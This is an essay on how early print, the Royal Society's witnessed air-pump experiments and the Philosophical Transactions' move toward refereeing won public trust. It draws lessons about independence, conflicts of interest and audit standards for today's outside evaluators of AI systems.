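# How scientific academies, journals and standards bodies won trust, and what AI evaluators can learn from them

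## How print unsettled trust, and who judges AI systems now

An epistemic authority is a person or body whose word others accept on matters they cannot check themselves. Patients rely on one when they take a prescribed drug, as do shoppers who buy a kettle because it carries a safety mark. Over the past four centuries, organisations have taken on much of this role. They include scientific academies, journals that ask outside experts to assess papers before printing them, testing laboratories, and standards bodies, which write agreed technical rules or test methods that others adopt. In the 2020s, AI evaluators began to seek similar standing. These organisations test AI systems built by others, or the safety practices of the developers.

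Neville (2021), in *Authorship, Book History, and the Effects of Artifacts*, a study of early printed books about plants, argues that an author's claim to expertise works only if readers are willing to recognise it. People can therefore trust a body that does not deserve it, or ignore one that does. A body deserves trust if its findings are usually right and it would publish an unwelcome one. The historian Steven Shapin, whose work Neville discusses, found that seventeenth-century England took the gentleman as its model of a truthful witness because his breeding and wealth supposedly left him with no stake in the outcome. Wealth may well remove one motive for lying, but it does not make anyone a better observer. People who write about AI also worry about misplaced trust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed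 system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### What print changed

Printing with movable type began in Mainz in the 1450s, and by the early sixteenth century every regional centre in Europe had presses. Elizabeth Eisenstein's *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968) estimates that a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little less than a year, while an average early printed edition ran to between two hundred and a thousand copies. A scholar who wanted twenty books had needed the labour of ten copyists, but before 1500 one printer was supplying twenty such scholars. Supply exceeded demand in some places, such as Augsburg, where one firm printed 36,000 books in a town with half that many people.

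The buyer of one of these books often could not easily tell who was responsible for it, or how closely it matched what the author wrote. Piracy, the unauthorised reprinting of another publisher's book, was common. The historian Adrian Johns, in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, reports that by about 1525 unauthorised versions of Martin Luther's German Bible were being printed at ninety times the rate of Luther's own printers. Authorised printers altered texts too. As craftsmen, they expected to interpret an author's copy for the reader, so an author who wanted control had to supervise the work in person. Some changes were mistakes, as when the English king's official Bible printer left "not" out of the commandment against adultery in 1631. Pirated editions of *Hamlet*, according to History News Network, had the prince say "To be or not to be, Aye, there's the point".

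Many books had no named author. The little *Herball*, an English guide to plants that first appeared in 1525, was anonymous, and several printers reissued it. People used such books to choose medicines, so a wrong description could harm them.

A quarrel that Neville reconstructs shows how hard it was for readers to tell good from bad. In 1542 Leonhart Fuchs, a physician and professor at Tübingen, published a large illustrated herbal in Basel under an imperial decree that forbade anyone else to print it. In the preface he attacked the Frankfurt printer Christian Egenolff, whose herbals, he wrote, were fuller of "stupid errors" than any others and used the same woodcut for two different species. Within about a year Egenolff published an edition of the ancient writer Dioscorides with copies of Fuchs's pictures. Another publisher had already sued him over copied woodcuts, and he had a defence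 ready. He argued that nobody can own a daffodil's likeness, because a daffodil can only look like a daffodil. He added that Fuchs had lifted much of his own text from other botanists. He had a point, since herbalists then worked largely by gathering and commenting on what others had written. When Fuchs published a second reply in March 1545, Egenolff's agents bought every copy on sale at the Frankfurt Book Fair, and Fuchs had to find a new publisher and print it again.

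Both men had a stake in the result. Fuchs presented his printer as a servant of scholarship and Egenolff as a man out for money, but that printer had invested heavily in the book, and Fuchs received an annual university subsidy towards the cost of publishing. Readers deciding which herbal to believe were hearing from two interested parties who each called the other a fraud.

### Did print make itself reliable?

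Historians disagree about how readers got to the point where they could usually take a printed book at face value. In the classic answer, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Eisenstein argued that the press itself supplied something new, which she called fixity. Scribes made new mistakes in each copy, whereas a printed edition gave hundreds of distant readers much the same text. Her evidence included the lists of errata that authors such as Erasmus attached to their books, which make sense only if all the copies share the same mistakes. Printed maps, charts and treatises also stayed available, so each generation could correct and extend them without first hunting for scattered fragments. "Typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning," she wrote (quoted on the website A Working Library). Cheaper books also helped, as Eisenstein had argued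 in 1968, because scholars could compare several texts side by side at home instead of travelling to consult them.

Johns answered Eisenstein in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that the press had no power of its own to fix texts. A text is fixed only in so far as people treat it as fixed, and it took them much work to be able to do so. Interviewed for *What's mine is not yours* (Reisz, 2010), he even said that uniform print runs did not exist in the early period, because craftsmen made the books by hand. He also took up Eisenstein's example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe and described the trouble Brahe had controlling what happened to his texts. In Johns's history, readers were wary and judged a book by what they knew of the people who printed and sold it. He calls the standing a book gained in this way its "credit".

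If that is right, the reliability of print came from institutions. One of these was the London book trade's Stationers' Company, which received its royal charter in 1557. *A Glorious Thing*, in the London Review of Books, describes the company's register, where members entered titles to claim the sole right to publish them. The register settled who owned a book, which could help readers find the genuine edition but not judge whether it was true. Scientific writers had to find other methods for that. *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, on the website kfitz, describes one in which writers formed a group that licensed books in its own name, so that readers could recognise them as credible. The Royal Society of London, with its witnessed experiments and its journal, is the case Johns studied most closely.

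Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, and Williams (2004) summarises the exchange in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*. Eisenstein called Johns's book impressive in many respects and thought they agreed more than reviewers had suggested. Her main complaint was that Johns thought nothing of jumping over hundreds of years and had conflated the founding of print shops across fifteenth-century Europe with the industrialisation of printing four centuries later. She believed he was treating the shift from script to print as inconsequential. Johns replied that he too counted the beginning of print culture among the most important episodes in Western history, and that he meant his book to supplement hers. But he also held that her approach had faults that were hard to fix from within, and that it could not easily accommodate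 newer scholarship, such as work on how people read.

Historians have not settled this dispute. In a review of a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, Johns (2006) listed a group of historians who held that people achieved uniformity with the press over a long period. He thought McKitterick had shown beyond doubt that standardisation was a cultural achievement to which the press only contributed, and had shown more fully than anyone before the many ways the new craft introduced variation instead of fixity. Peter Stallybrass grants that most scholars in the field believe Johns discredited Eisenstein, but argues that her central claim, that printing had revolutionary effects, is even stronger than she proposed. Neville objects that Johns takes his evidence mainly from the later seventeenth century and uses "piracy" so broadly that it would cover almost any sixteenth-century herbal. Neville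 also argues that Johns has trouble explaining why thousands of people bought the anonymous herbals, which had no author to vouch for them and, before 1557, no chartered company either.

That last point is a real difficulty for Johns, and it suggests that readers of a cheap and useful book may not have asked for much reassurance. But his account explains more about the narrower question of how readers came to believe claims about nature. Eisenstein's evidence shows that print made checking possible, because two people in different cities could look at the same page and find the same error. But a press copies a false woodcut as faithfully as a true one, so no one could tell from identical copies whether Fuchs or Egenolff had the plant right. Someone had to check, and readers needed a reason to believe whoever did.

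### Who judges AI systems

Most of what the public knows about the safety of a new AI model comes from the company that built it, which tests the model and publishes the results. The company has the best access to the model and also the most to gain from a favorable report.

Outside evaluators now check this work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, are expanding their work with these evaluators, but that doubts remain about the state of the science and the field's independence. Some of these doubts are political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in the dangers of AI.

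AI evaluators include non-profit organisations, such as the research lab Transluce, and commercial firms that sell testing or auditing. Governments have also set up their own, among them Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Any of these evaluators can have a conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, career or loyalty that could bias it, or that others could reasonably think biases it. A commercial firm may want repeat business from the developer it tests, a non-profit may depend on a few donors with strong views, and a state institute answers to ministers who may want their country's AI industry to grow. In the worst case, an evaluator comes to serve those it examines, which is known as capture.

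These organisations do two jobs that public debate often confuses. An evaluation measures what a system does. An evaluator might give a model a hundred requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it carries out. An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria, such as whether a developer ran the tests that its safety policy requires. An evaluation needs a task and a way of scoring it, but an audit also needs somebody to have decided beforehand what counts as a pass. For AI, that step is largely missing. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit.

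Lawmakers are seeking AI audits before there is an agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable results. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, conducted by AI evaluators. Without an agreed line, a government that asks for an audit may instead get an evaluation, which is only a set of measurements. Key companies have committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, but access does not guarantee useful results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how anyone can ensure them.

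### Four questions, and what the answers can show

Academies, laboratories and AI evaluators differ in many ways, so comparing them requires asking the same four questions about each: who chose the examiner, who paid, who could check the result, and what happened after an error.

In the herbal quarrel, Fuchs appointed himself judge of Egenolff's books, and his university and his printer paid. Anyone with a copy of Egenolff's herbal and some knowledge of plants could check whether one woodcut stood for two species. The imperial decree dealt with copying and gave nobody the job of ruling on botanical errors, so the two men went on publishing against each other.

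Who chooses and pays an examiner matters because it affects what the examiner has reason to find. It matters less when outsiders can repeat the work, because a biased examiner is then likely to be exposed. When nobody else can check the work, the public has little besides the examiner's motives to judge it by.

A body's own account of its reputation is poor evidence that it won trust. It is much stronger evidence if opponents accepted its adverse findings, because they had every reason to dispute them. Reliance by insurers, courts or governments also counts, since they stand to lose money or face challenge if the body is wrong. That reliance is weaker evidence where the law requires it, because people will then use the body's verdict whether or not they believe it. Another sign is that people kept believing the body after it made a public mistake. These are all evidence that people trusted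 the body, but whether they were right to do so depends more on who could check its work and how it dealt with its errors.

The seven historical cases and three recent ones from AI are a small and deliberate selection, and a different selection might lead to different conclusions. Cases like these can show how a particular arrangement worked or broke down, and a single case can refute the claim that some safeguard always works, but they cannot show how often it works.

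The selection also favours institutions that survived. These keep archives and celebrate anniversaries, and in the process they present a neater version of their own past. Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues (2022), in *A History of Scientific Journals*, describe how the Royal Society marked the 350th anniversary of its *Philosophical Transactions* in 2015 on the assumption that the scientific journal was invented in 1665. The historians had used that story themselves, in an exhibition and in their case for research funding, but came to find it limiting. The *Transactions* began as one scholar's commercial side-line and became the Society's chief business only in the nineteenth century. Anyone who studies only the mature institution could easily credit its success to features it acquired long after people began to trust it.

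Failed bodies and the losing sides of old disputes are much harder to study. No copy survives of the pamphlet that Egenolff's agents bought up in Frankfurt. Historians know of its fate from Fuchs, who told the story in the second edition.

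## The Royal Society: experiments performed before witnesses

In November 1660 a group of men who met weekly at Gresham College in London adopted a formal constitution and founded what became the Royal Society. They wanted to learn about nature by experiment. Most people who heard about an experiment couldn't repeat it, whereas a reader who doubted Fuchs's herbal could go and look at the plant. The members therefore had to find another way to convince people.

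The Royal Society's most famous instrument was the air-pump of Robert Boyle, a wealthy son of the Earl of Cork. Boyle published forty-three experiments with it in 1660 as *New Experiments Physico-Mechanical*. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, the historians Shapin and Schaffer (1985) use these experiments to examine how everyone else came to accept as fact something a few people saw in a room. They argue that Boyle relied on three techniques: the machine, a new way of writing reports, and rules of conduct for disputes.

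### The machine

Boyle's assistant Robert Hooke and the instrument maker Ralph Greatorex built the pump in 1658 and 1659. Shapin and Schaffer (1985) describe how it worked in *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of the same book. A glass globe holding about thirty quarts sat on a brass cylinder, with a tap between them. The cylinder contained a piston capped with leather. The operator shut the tap, cranked the piston to the top and pulled it down, leaving an empty space above it. When he opened the tap, some of the air in the globe spread into that space. He then shut the tap, opened a small valve and pushed the piston up to drive this air out. Each stroke removed some of the remaining air and took more effort than the one before.

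Air leaked back into Boyle's pump wherever two parts met. He sealed the joints with cement and poured salad oil around the piston. For cracks in the glass, he recommended a paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water.

In the experiment he valued most, Boyle put a mercury barometer inside the globe. The barometer was a tube of mercury, closed at the top, with its open end in a dish of mercury. In ordinary air the column stays about thirty inches high. Boyle thought that air pressing on the mercury in the dish held the column up, so he expected it to drop as the pump removed the air. It fell almost to the level of the dish.

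Boyle separated what he had seen from why it happened. He compared nature to a clock, whose hands anyone can read without knowing what wheels turn them. He was certain that the mercury fell. He was also confident that air has a "spring", meaning that it pushes outward when squeezed, but he declined to say what gave it this property. He used "vacuum", a word philosophers had argued over for centuries, to mean only a space with almost no air in it, and he took no position on whether a space could be completely empty.

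Boyle did not always separate fact from hypothesis clearly. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, points out that Boyle sometimes called the spring of the air a hypothesis but in practice treated it as a fact. By refusing to discuss its cause, he removed the spring itself from the topics on which he allowed disagreement.

### Witnesses in the room and on the page

Boyle did not think one man's report of an experiment was enough to establish a fact. He compared it to testimony in a murder trial, where a single witness was not enough to convict the accused but two equally credible witnesses ordinarily were. Thomas Sprat, who wrote the Society's first history in 1667, argued that if courts took away lives and estates on the word of two or three people, readers could hardly complain when the Society offered them sixty or a hundred.

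Boyle carried out his trials in front of others, and for the important ones he named those present. For the barometer experiment he listed John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, all professors with mathematical training. Hooke drew up a procedure under which some of the witnesses to an experiment would sign its written record. Shapin contrasts the Society's early air-pump trials, held in its ordinary meeting rooms, with the work of the alchemists, whom the experimenters accused of working in secret.

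Only a limited number of people could watch an experiment in person, and Boyle also wanted others to repeat the work. He wrote the *New Experiments* as a letter to his nephew, with enough detail for him to repeat the experiments. But about seven years later, Boyle admitted that he had heard of only "one or two engines" fit for use, and in the 1670s he was still complaining that hardly anybody repeated his trials.

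The written report had to persuade readers who would never see a pump. Shapin calls the technique virtual witnessing, which means describing an experiment so fully that readers can picture it and feel no need to have been there. Boyle apologised for his long-windedness but defended it, because he wanted to show all the circumstances of a trial at once, even if that took very long sentences. He paid for engravings that showed his own pump, with its shadows and cut-away parts, instead of a simplified diagram. In one engraving, a mouse lies dead in the globe. He also left a visible gap on the page between his account of each experiment and his thoughts about it, and he qualified those thoughts throughout with words like "perhaps" and "it seems".

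He also described trials that went wrong. Beginners would be less discouraged if they knew that the expert had failed too, and a man who printed his failures was less likely to be hiding anything. This is a good but limited reason to trust a report, because every writer has to choose which circumstances to mention, as Shapin says, and even a very long account leaves some out.

The third technique was good manners. In a 1657 essay, Boyle set out the rule that one should speak of people with civility and of things with freedom. He reasoned that if he argued politely against a man's opinion, he had only to persuade him, but if he insulted him, he also had to overcome his resentment. In *The Sceptical Chymist* (1661), he showed how to argue this way through an imaginary conversation in which philosophers of rival schools disagree without losing their tempers.

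Real disputes were rougher. Wallis had mocked the philosopher Thomas Hobbes for his humble origins, and Hobbes called one of Wallis's criticisms "all error and railing, that is, stinking wind". Under Boyle's rule, critics could instead attack his explanations as hard as they liked and still accept his experiments. Francis Linus, a Jesuit, denied that air had the spring Boyle claimed for it but raised no objection to the experiments, and Boyle congratulated him on taking the trouble to do some of his own.

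### Hobbes's objections

Hobbes was in his seventies and famous across Europe, but he was never a member of the Society. In August 1661 he published *Dialogus physicus*, a Latin dialogue in which he questions a supporter of the experimenters. Shapin and Schaffer printed what they believe is its first English translation.

Hobbes first objected that the Society's meetings were not open to the public. In his dialogue, a supporter of the Society explains that about fifty men meet at Gresham College. Hobbes asks why anyone who wishes cannot come and give an opinion, and the supporter admits that the place is not public. Hobbes replies that whoever controls it could turn the fifty into a hundred if he liked. Someone had therefore chosen the witnesses who vouched for the experiments. Hobbes added that even the members did not all watch every trial together. A member who missed one had to rely on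 other people's word, as he would with a history book, which the Society said it did not trust.

Hobbes was sure that the air pump itself leaked. He argued that the leather could not touch the brass at every point, that the force of pumping would stretch the cylinder slightly, and that any grit between the surfaces would let air through. In a later book he admitted that the fit was "close enough to keep out straw and feathers". He also believed that air contained a part so fine that no seal could stop it. If so, the globe was always full, and pumping only set up a violent wind inside it. Hobbes agreed that animals died in the globe and that candles went out, but he attributed both to the wind.

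Hobbes's deepest objection would have applied even if the pump had worked perfectly. For him, philosophy meant showing how effects follow from causes with the certainty of geometry. He thought one experiment was enough for anyone who could reason from an effect to its cause, and that more experiments would not help anyone who couldn't. Every experiment also depended on assumptions about how the apparatus worked, which a critic could always challenge. Whatever cause Boyle suggested, Hobbes could offer a different one that fitted the same observations. He wrote that anyone with spare money could buy furnaces and engines, but that such people were "never the more philosophers for all this". He had lived through the English civil war, which he blamed partly on rival authorities with rival doctrines, and he did not want knowledge to rest on anything that left people free to disagree.

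Boyle answered Hobbes in 1662 and returned to the argument for more than a decade. He designed a new pump with its cylinder under water to stop the leaks, and asked Hobbes how air could slip past a submerged piston. This was a little unfair, because Hobbes had been criticising the old pump, and it came close to conceding his point. Boyle had admitted some leakage from the start, and in July 1662 the Society sent its own pump to a workman because the piston and the top of the cylinder did not meet properly.

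Boyle accepted that a substance fine enough to pass through any seal might exist, and he looked for it. He put a bellows inside the emptied globe and aimed it at a feather, and in other trials at a tiny windmill. Neither moved. He concluded that if the substance existed, it had no effect that his experiments could detect, so nobody should use it to explain the results.

Boyle replied to the larger argument by saying that Hobbes had not denied any of the facts and had contributed no new ones. He thought that people who criticised experiments ought to do some. He also argued that a designed experiment, unlike casual observation, might show which of several possible causes was the true one.

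Boyle had less to say about who could attend the Society's meetings. He protested that Hobbes was blaming the Society for one member's views. He added that the Society had proposed to repeat his experiments rather than take his results on trust, and that he had given it his pump for that purpose. This was a fair answer to anyone who suspected that members did not check each other's work, but it did not explain who was allowed to become a member.

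In one case Hobbes and Boyle agreed on a test. Two smooth marble discs will stick together when pressed face to face. Boyle believed the surrounding air held them together, so they should fall apart in the emptied globe. When he tried it for his first book, they stayed together, even with a small weight hanging from the lower disc. He printed the failure and blamed the air left in the globe. Hobbes was delighted and declared that there could be no better argument against a vacuum. But he also had the supporter in his dialogue say that if the marbles did separate, nobody could doubt Boyle's explanation.

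Boyle tried again with the new pump, a different lubricant and a weight of up to a pound. At the sixteenth stroke the marbles fell apart. When he put them back together inside the globe, they would not stick together until he let the air back in. He published the result in 1669. Hobbes never acknowledged it, and in 1678 he still cited the marbles as evidence for his own side.

Shapin and Schaffer observe that Boyle had changed so much that this was arguably a different experiment, and that a hostile reader could have said the heavier weight pulled the marble discs apart. The second half of the trial answers much of that complaint, since the discs stuck together again only when the air returned. Their book ends "Hobbes was right", meaning that people, not reality, are responsible for what we know. Hobbes was right that the pump leaked and that the room was closed. But the experiments with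 the discs count against the broader conclusion, because in 1660 the discs stayed together even though Boyle had the machine and the witnesses and badly wanted them to separate.

### Huygens and the water that would not fall

Boyle's method ultimately depended on others being able to reproduce his results, and in the 1660s very few could try. Shapin could trace only six or seven air pumps like Boyle's in the decade after the first one. Each was expensive and constantly under repair.

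According to Shapin and Schaffer, nobody built a working version of Boyle's air pump from his written description alone. The Dutch mathematician and astronomer Christiaan Huygens watched the trials in London in the spring of 1661 and built his own pump that autumn. He also helped a group in Paris get one. Otto von Guericke in Germany and the experimental academy in Florence both had Boyle's full account but did not build the pump. Guericke already had a pump of his own design and may not have wanted another, but the pattern fits Boyle's complaints that people seldom managed to copy him.

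In December 1661 Huygens was checking how well his pump worked. He filled a glass tube with water, stood it upside down in a flask of water and placed both in the pump's globe. As he pumped the air out, the water in the tube dropped, as Boyle's theory predicted. But bubbles kept appearing in the water, and he wanted to know whether they were ordinary air. So he left some water in the emptied globe for many hours to draw the bubbles out, then repeated the trial. This time the water stayed at the top of the tube, even though almost no air was left in the globe to hold it up. When he let in a single small bubble, the water came down.

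This result, later known as anomalous suspension, was awkward for Boyle, because if air pressure held up the column, the column should have fallen when the air was gone. Huygens thought that some other, finer fluid must be holding it up. He also took the effect as a sign of a very good pump, and he believed that his was better than Boyle's.

In London, Boyle and Hooke thought instead that Huygens had left too much air in the globe. Boyle advised him to put in a gauge, such as a small bladder whose swelling would show how much air remained. They said they questioned "only the stanchness of his pump", not his reasoning. Huygens replied that he had done the experiment more than thirty times and had already used bladders. Throughout 1662, nobody in England could reproduce his result. The Society's pump leaked too badly for a fair trial, and at one point Robert Moray, a member who wrote to Huygens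 regularly, wondered whether English water was different from Dutch water.

Neither side could settle the matter by argument. The English needed a good pump to find out whether the effect was real, but Huygens judged a pump by whether it produced the effect. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

The deadlock broke only after Huygens came to London in June 1663, when the Society elected him a member. On 1 July he tried the experiment on the Society's pump and failed, though he agreed that the pump was airtight. Hooke got the experiment to work within about a week. Henry Power, a physician from Halifax, got the same result with a colleague after they spent at least two days drawing the bubbles out of the water. Later that summer the experiment succeeded two or three times in a tube seven feet long, while Boyle and Lord Brouncker, the Society's president,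 watched.

Boyle accepted that the water had stayed up, though he complained that there was still no gauge. He then tried mercury in the open air, without a pump, and found that once he had carefully removed the bubbles it could stand at fifty-two inches instead of the usual thirty. He told a colleague that this did not overthrow the spring of the air but required some further property. He had earlier added the spring to the older theory that air has weight in the same way, after his pump had shown that theory to be "not false but insufficient". A modern explanation would start from surface tension and the attraction between liquid and glass, so Huygens was right that the water stayed up but did not need his new fluid to explain it.

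The English had good reason to doubt the result, since they knew from experience how easily a pump could mislead. But the result was correct, and they doubted it for about eighteen months. The experimenter had written a detailed report with diagrams, based on dozens of repetitions, yet he had to travel to London before they believed him. Boyle had designed his own reports to make such trips unnecessary.

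### Gentlemen, experts and lawyers

Shapin thinks social rank did much to make people believe Boyle more readily. An Oxford professor counted as a better witness than an Oxfordshire peasant, and Boyle's modest writing impressed readers because they knew that an earl's son had no need to be modest. In a later book (1994), Shapin centred his explanation on the gentleman's reputation for truthfulness and argued that the experimenters adopted the code of gentlemanly conversation.

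Two other historians have disputed this. Mordechai Feingold replied that skill counted for more than birth. Barbara Shapiro traced the method of establishing facts to the English law courts, which had long experience in weighing testimony.

Boyle's words give both of them some support. He described Wallis as a very competent judge of the matter in hand, and he said that a witness needed to be knowledgeable about what he reported as well as honest. Boyle and Sprat compared themselves to courts. Shapin quotes all these passages, so the dispute is about how much weight to give them. Experimenters in Florence and Rome also relied on trustworthy observers, which makes it harder to explain the practice by English manners alone.

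In the Huygens affair, nobody in London suggested that Huygens, who came from a distinguished family, was lying, but his standing did not get his result accepted. Its acceptance depended on Hooke, who had begun as Boyle's assistant and could make the London pump work when others could not. Rank seems to have determined who was admitted to the room and whose good faith went unquestioned, but whether people then believed a surprising result depended much more on skill.

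### A slow and partial success

The Society was something of a joke in its early years, though Boyle's admirers later wrote as though he had convinced everyone at once. Charles II was its patron, but Samuel Pepys recorded in 1664 that the King "mightily laughed" at its members for spending all their time weighing air. The King also bet on how their experiments would turn out. He gave Hobbes a pension and kept his portrait at Whitehall, so his patronage of the Society did not show that Boyle had won the argument.

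Thomas Shadwell's comedy *The Virtuoso* satirized the experimenters on the London stage in 1676. Its hero, Sir Nicholas Gimcrack, weighs the air. Shapin reads him as a portrait of Boyle and finds that most of the best jokes mock his tangled sentences. Audiences were laughing at a style that Boyle had developed to make readers trust him.

Fyfe and Moxham (2016) found in *Making public ahead of print* that by the early 1750s experiments had disappeared from the Royal Society's meetings, and members listened to papers being read aloud instead. By then the Society's authority rested on written reports and the journal that printed them.

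### The four questions

The Society chose its own examiners. In December 1660 it limited its membership to fifty-five, not counting noblemen of the rank of baron or above. It dropped the limit three months later and had 115 members by May 1663. But existing members still decided whom to admit, and Boyle decided which witnesses to name in his books.

Boyle paid for the first pump himself. One of the main arguments for scientific societies was that members could share the cost of such instruments. The members also hoped for money from the King, who rarely gave any. So no customer was paying for a particular answer. But the members had a stake of their own, because they wanted their way of studying nature to prevail over that of men like Hobbes.

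Anyone who could read Boyle's books could look for faults in them, and Hobbes found real ones without using an air pump. But repeating the experiments was very expensive and usually required visiting someone who already knew how to do them, so perhaps only one or two dozen people in Europe could.

When a trial failed, Boyle generally said so in print and improved the machine, but nobody could make him report every failure. He never published an account of anomalous suspension, although he had seen it himself and it was the most serious difficulty his theory had met.

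## The Philosophical Transactions: from one editor to refereeing

Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665 as his own business. Most readers knew the Society through the journal, but nearly ninety years passed before the Society owned it. Many people believe that Oldenburg also began peer review, the practice of asking experts to assess a paper before a journal accepts it. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965*, trace much of this belief to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who discussed the early Society and then skipped to the twentieth century. Academics only started using the phrase "peer review" around the time that article appeared.

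Some evidence supports the belief. When the Society's governing Council approved the first issue, it ordered that some members review each future issue before the Council licensed it. But every book published in England then needed a licence, and licensers looked for sedition and heresy, not scientific errors. Moxham and Fyfe found only one recorded case in which the Society refused to license a work, and no clear case in which it rejected an item for the *Transactions*.

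### One man's journal

Oldenburg was a German who had settled in London, and the Society paid him nothing. In 1664 he tried to sell a handwritten newsletter for £6 to £10 a year but struggled to find subscribers. The following January a printed digest of learned news, the *Journal des Sçavans*, appeared in Paris, and two months later he brought out the *Philosophical Transactions*. His booksellers agreed to pay him £3 per printed sheet, which should have earned him over £70 a year. By 1667 he was complaining that he had never made more than £40, little more than his rent.

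Oldenburg had to find his material, mostly in letters from abroad and in other people's books, whereas a modern editor chooses among papers that authors send in. According to Fyfe and colleagues, the first issue had ten items in sixteen pages, on subjects from a spot on Jupiter to a deformed calf. Only one came from the Society's own work, and Oldenburg had copied two from the Paris journal without saying so. He translated and shortened what he received, and often combined several people's reports.

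Oldenburg's readers therefore depended on his judgement of his correspondents. He helped his readers by naming the people through whom a report had reached him, and he sometimes asked for more evidence. When Christoph Sand wrote from Hamburg about how pearls form, Oldenburg found the claim new "but destitute of proof" and asked Sand for his grounds.

In May 1666 Oldenburg told readers that it was "a meer mistake" to think the Society published the *Transactions*. The mistake was understandable, since he used the Society's licence and printers and benefited from its name. But the Society published its own research in separate books. Fyfe and colleagues found only three clear occasions in his lifetime when it gave him editorial orders. In one case, it delayed Hooke's criticism of Isaac Newton's paper on colours, out of courtesy to Newton.

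Oldenburg was also Boyle's translator and literary agent, which was his only reliable income in the early years. In 1669 George Sinclair, a Scottish philosopher who had disagreed with Boyle, complained in print that the Society had failed to record his ideas. Oldenburg quickly published a rebuttal and accused Sinclair of plagiarising Boyle. Huygens complained in the same year that Oldenburg had printed Christopher Wren's laws of motion without mentioning Huygens's own, which were very similar. Oldenburg sent him an explanation and later printed his version. Fyfe and colleagues attribute the difference in treatment to the two men's standing. Sinclair had lost his university post, while Huygens was rich and well connected. Sinclair had also attacked Oldenburg's employer, and no one else at the journal could have reconsidered his complaint.

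### The takeover of 1752

After Oldenburg died in 1677, later secretaries of the Society edited the *Transactions*, still in a private capacity, but hardly anyone outside the Society noticed the distinction. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist, apothecary and actor who had failed to become a fellow, exploited the confusion in *A Review of the Works of the Royal Society*, which blamed the Society for the silliest papers in the back issues. One described how hunters in Ceylon caught ducks by wading into the water with a pot over their heads and pulling the birds under by the legs. Hill mocked it by suggesting that a hunter tie fat bacon to a long string, which one duck after another would swallow and excrete until they were all strung together.

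Hill had a grudge, above all against the president, Martin Folkes, but many of the papers he mocked were trivial. In January 1752 the journal's editor died. A week later the Earl of Macclesfield, who would soon replace Folkes, urged the Council to take charge of the journal, because the public and "more especially" foreigners believed that the Society approved what it published. The Society took over the editing and the costs. From then until 1990 the *Transactions* officially had no editor.

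A Committee of Papers made the decisions instead. A fellow of the Society first had to put a paper forward, and the president and secretaries decided whether to have it read aloud at a meeting. The secretary then wrote a summary for the minutes. About every six weeks the committee listened to the summaries in order and voted on each paper by secret ballot, without discussion. Any member could ask to hear the full text. The committee could also call in a fellow who knew the subject, though its minutes record only five such cases between 1780 and 1815.

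The ban on discussion was supposed to stop senior members from swaying the rest. The secret ballot also kept a disappointed author from knowing whom to blame, and let one gentleman reject another's work without starting a quarrel. Hill had wanted a separate panel of specialists that excluded the president and secretaries. The Council appointed itself instead, and ruled that the committee could not meet without the president or his deputy. In 1774 the president felt able to predict, before the vote, that the committee would accept a paper by Joseph Banks.

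### Why the Society would not vouch for its papers

In the first volume under the new rules, the Society printed a notice that it repeated until the late 1950s. In it, the Society said its rule was "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject". The committee chose papers because the subject was important or unusual, or because the author had treated it well. Authors alone were responsible for "the certainty of the facts, or propriety of the reasonings".

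The Society had a practical reason for printing this notice: inventors liked to advertise its support for their schemes. An early draft dwelt on this danger even more than the final version did. The Society also could not have backed up a larger claim, because its committee voted mostly on summaries and did not repeat experiments. The Paris Academy of Sciences, which judged inventions for the king, did retest some of what outsiders sent it. But its volumes came out two or three years late, while a paper could appear in the *Transactions* within six months.

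The notice made clear how little the committee had checked, and it left room for findings that were too new for anyone to be sure of. The *Monthly Review* read it that way in 1754, describing the papers as hints that others could follow up with experiments. Other learned societies adopted the idea. Manchester's Literary and Philosophical Society admitted in its first volume that a majority vote "is not an infallible test of excellence".

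But the notice was also convenient for the Society, because a body that has never vouched for a paper need never announce that the paper was wrong. A disclaimer also protects readers only if they believe it, and they had less and less reason to believe this one as the committee grew choosier and publication became an honour. Around 1800 the Society printed between 65 and 75 per cent of the papers read at its meetings, but by the 1850s it printed only about 30 per cent in the *Transactions*.

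### Written reports

Two fellows attacked the system in 1830. Charles Babbage, the mathematician, wanted a smaller Society of active researchers and thought publication in the *Transactions* could help show who deserved to belong, provided papers were chosen carefully. In *Reflections on the Decline of Science in England* he published the proposals of an internal committee he had served on, which wanted examiners to have enough time to study each paper and to be able to question its author. Augustus Granville, a physician, went through the minute books for his anonymous *Science Without a Head*. He found that some committee members had "not the smallest pretension to any knowledge" of the subjects they voted on, and that often very few members turned up.

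The Duke of Sussex, who won that year's contested election for president, announced a remedy in November 1832. The Society would print no paper in the *Transactions* without a written report from at least one member of the Council. At first pairs of members wrote these reports together, for publication, as their counterparts did in Paris. Agreeing on a report soon proved difficult. John Lubbock, the treasurer, disliked the mathematics in a paper by the astronomer George Airy, while his partner William Whewell thought Lubbock's objections hardly affected the paper's merits. They exchanged several letters before Lubbock would sign. The Society was also unwilling to embarrass authors in public, so it could print only favourable reports. Within a year it gave up joint, public reports, and referees began to write separately and in confidence.

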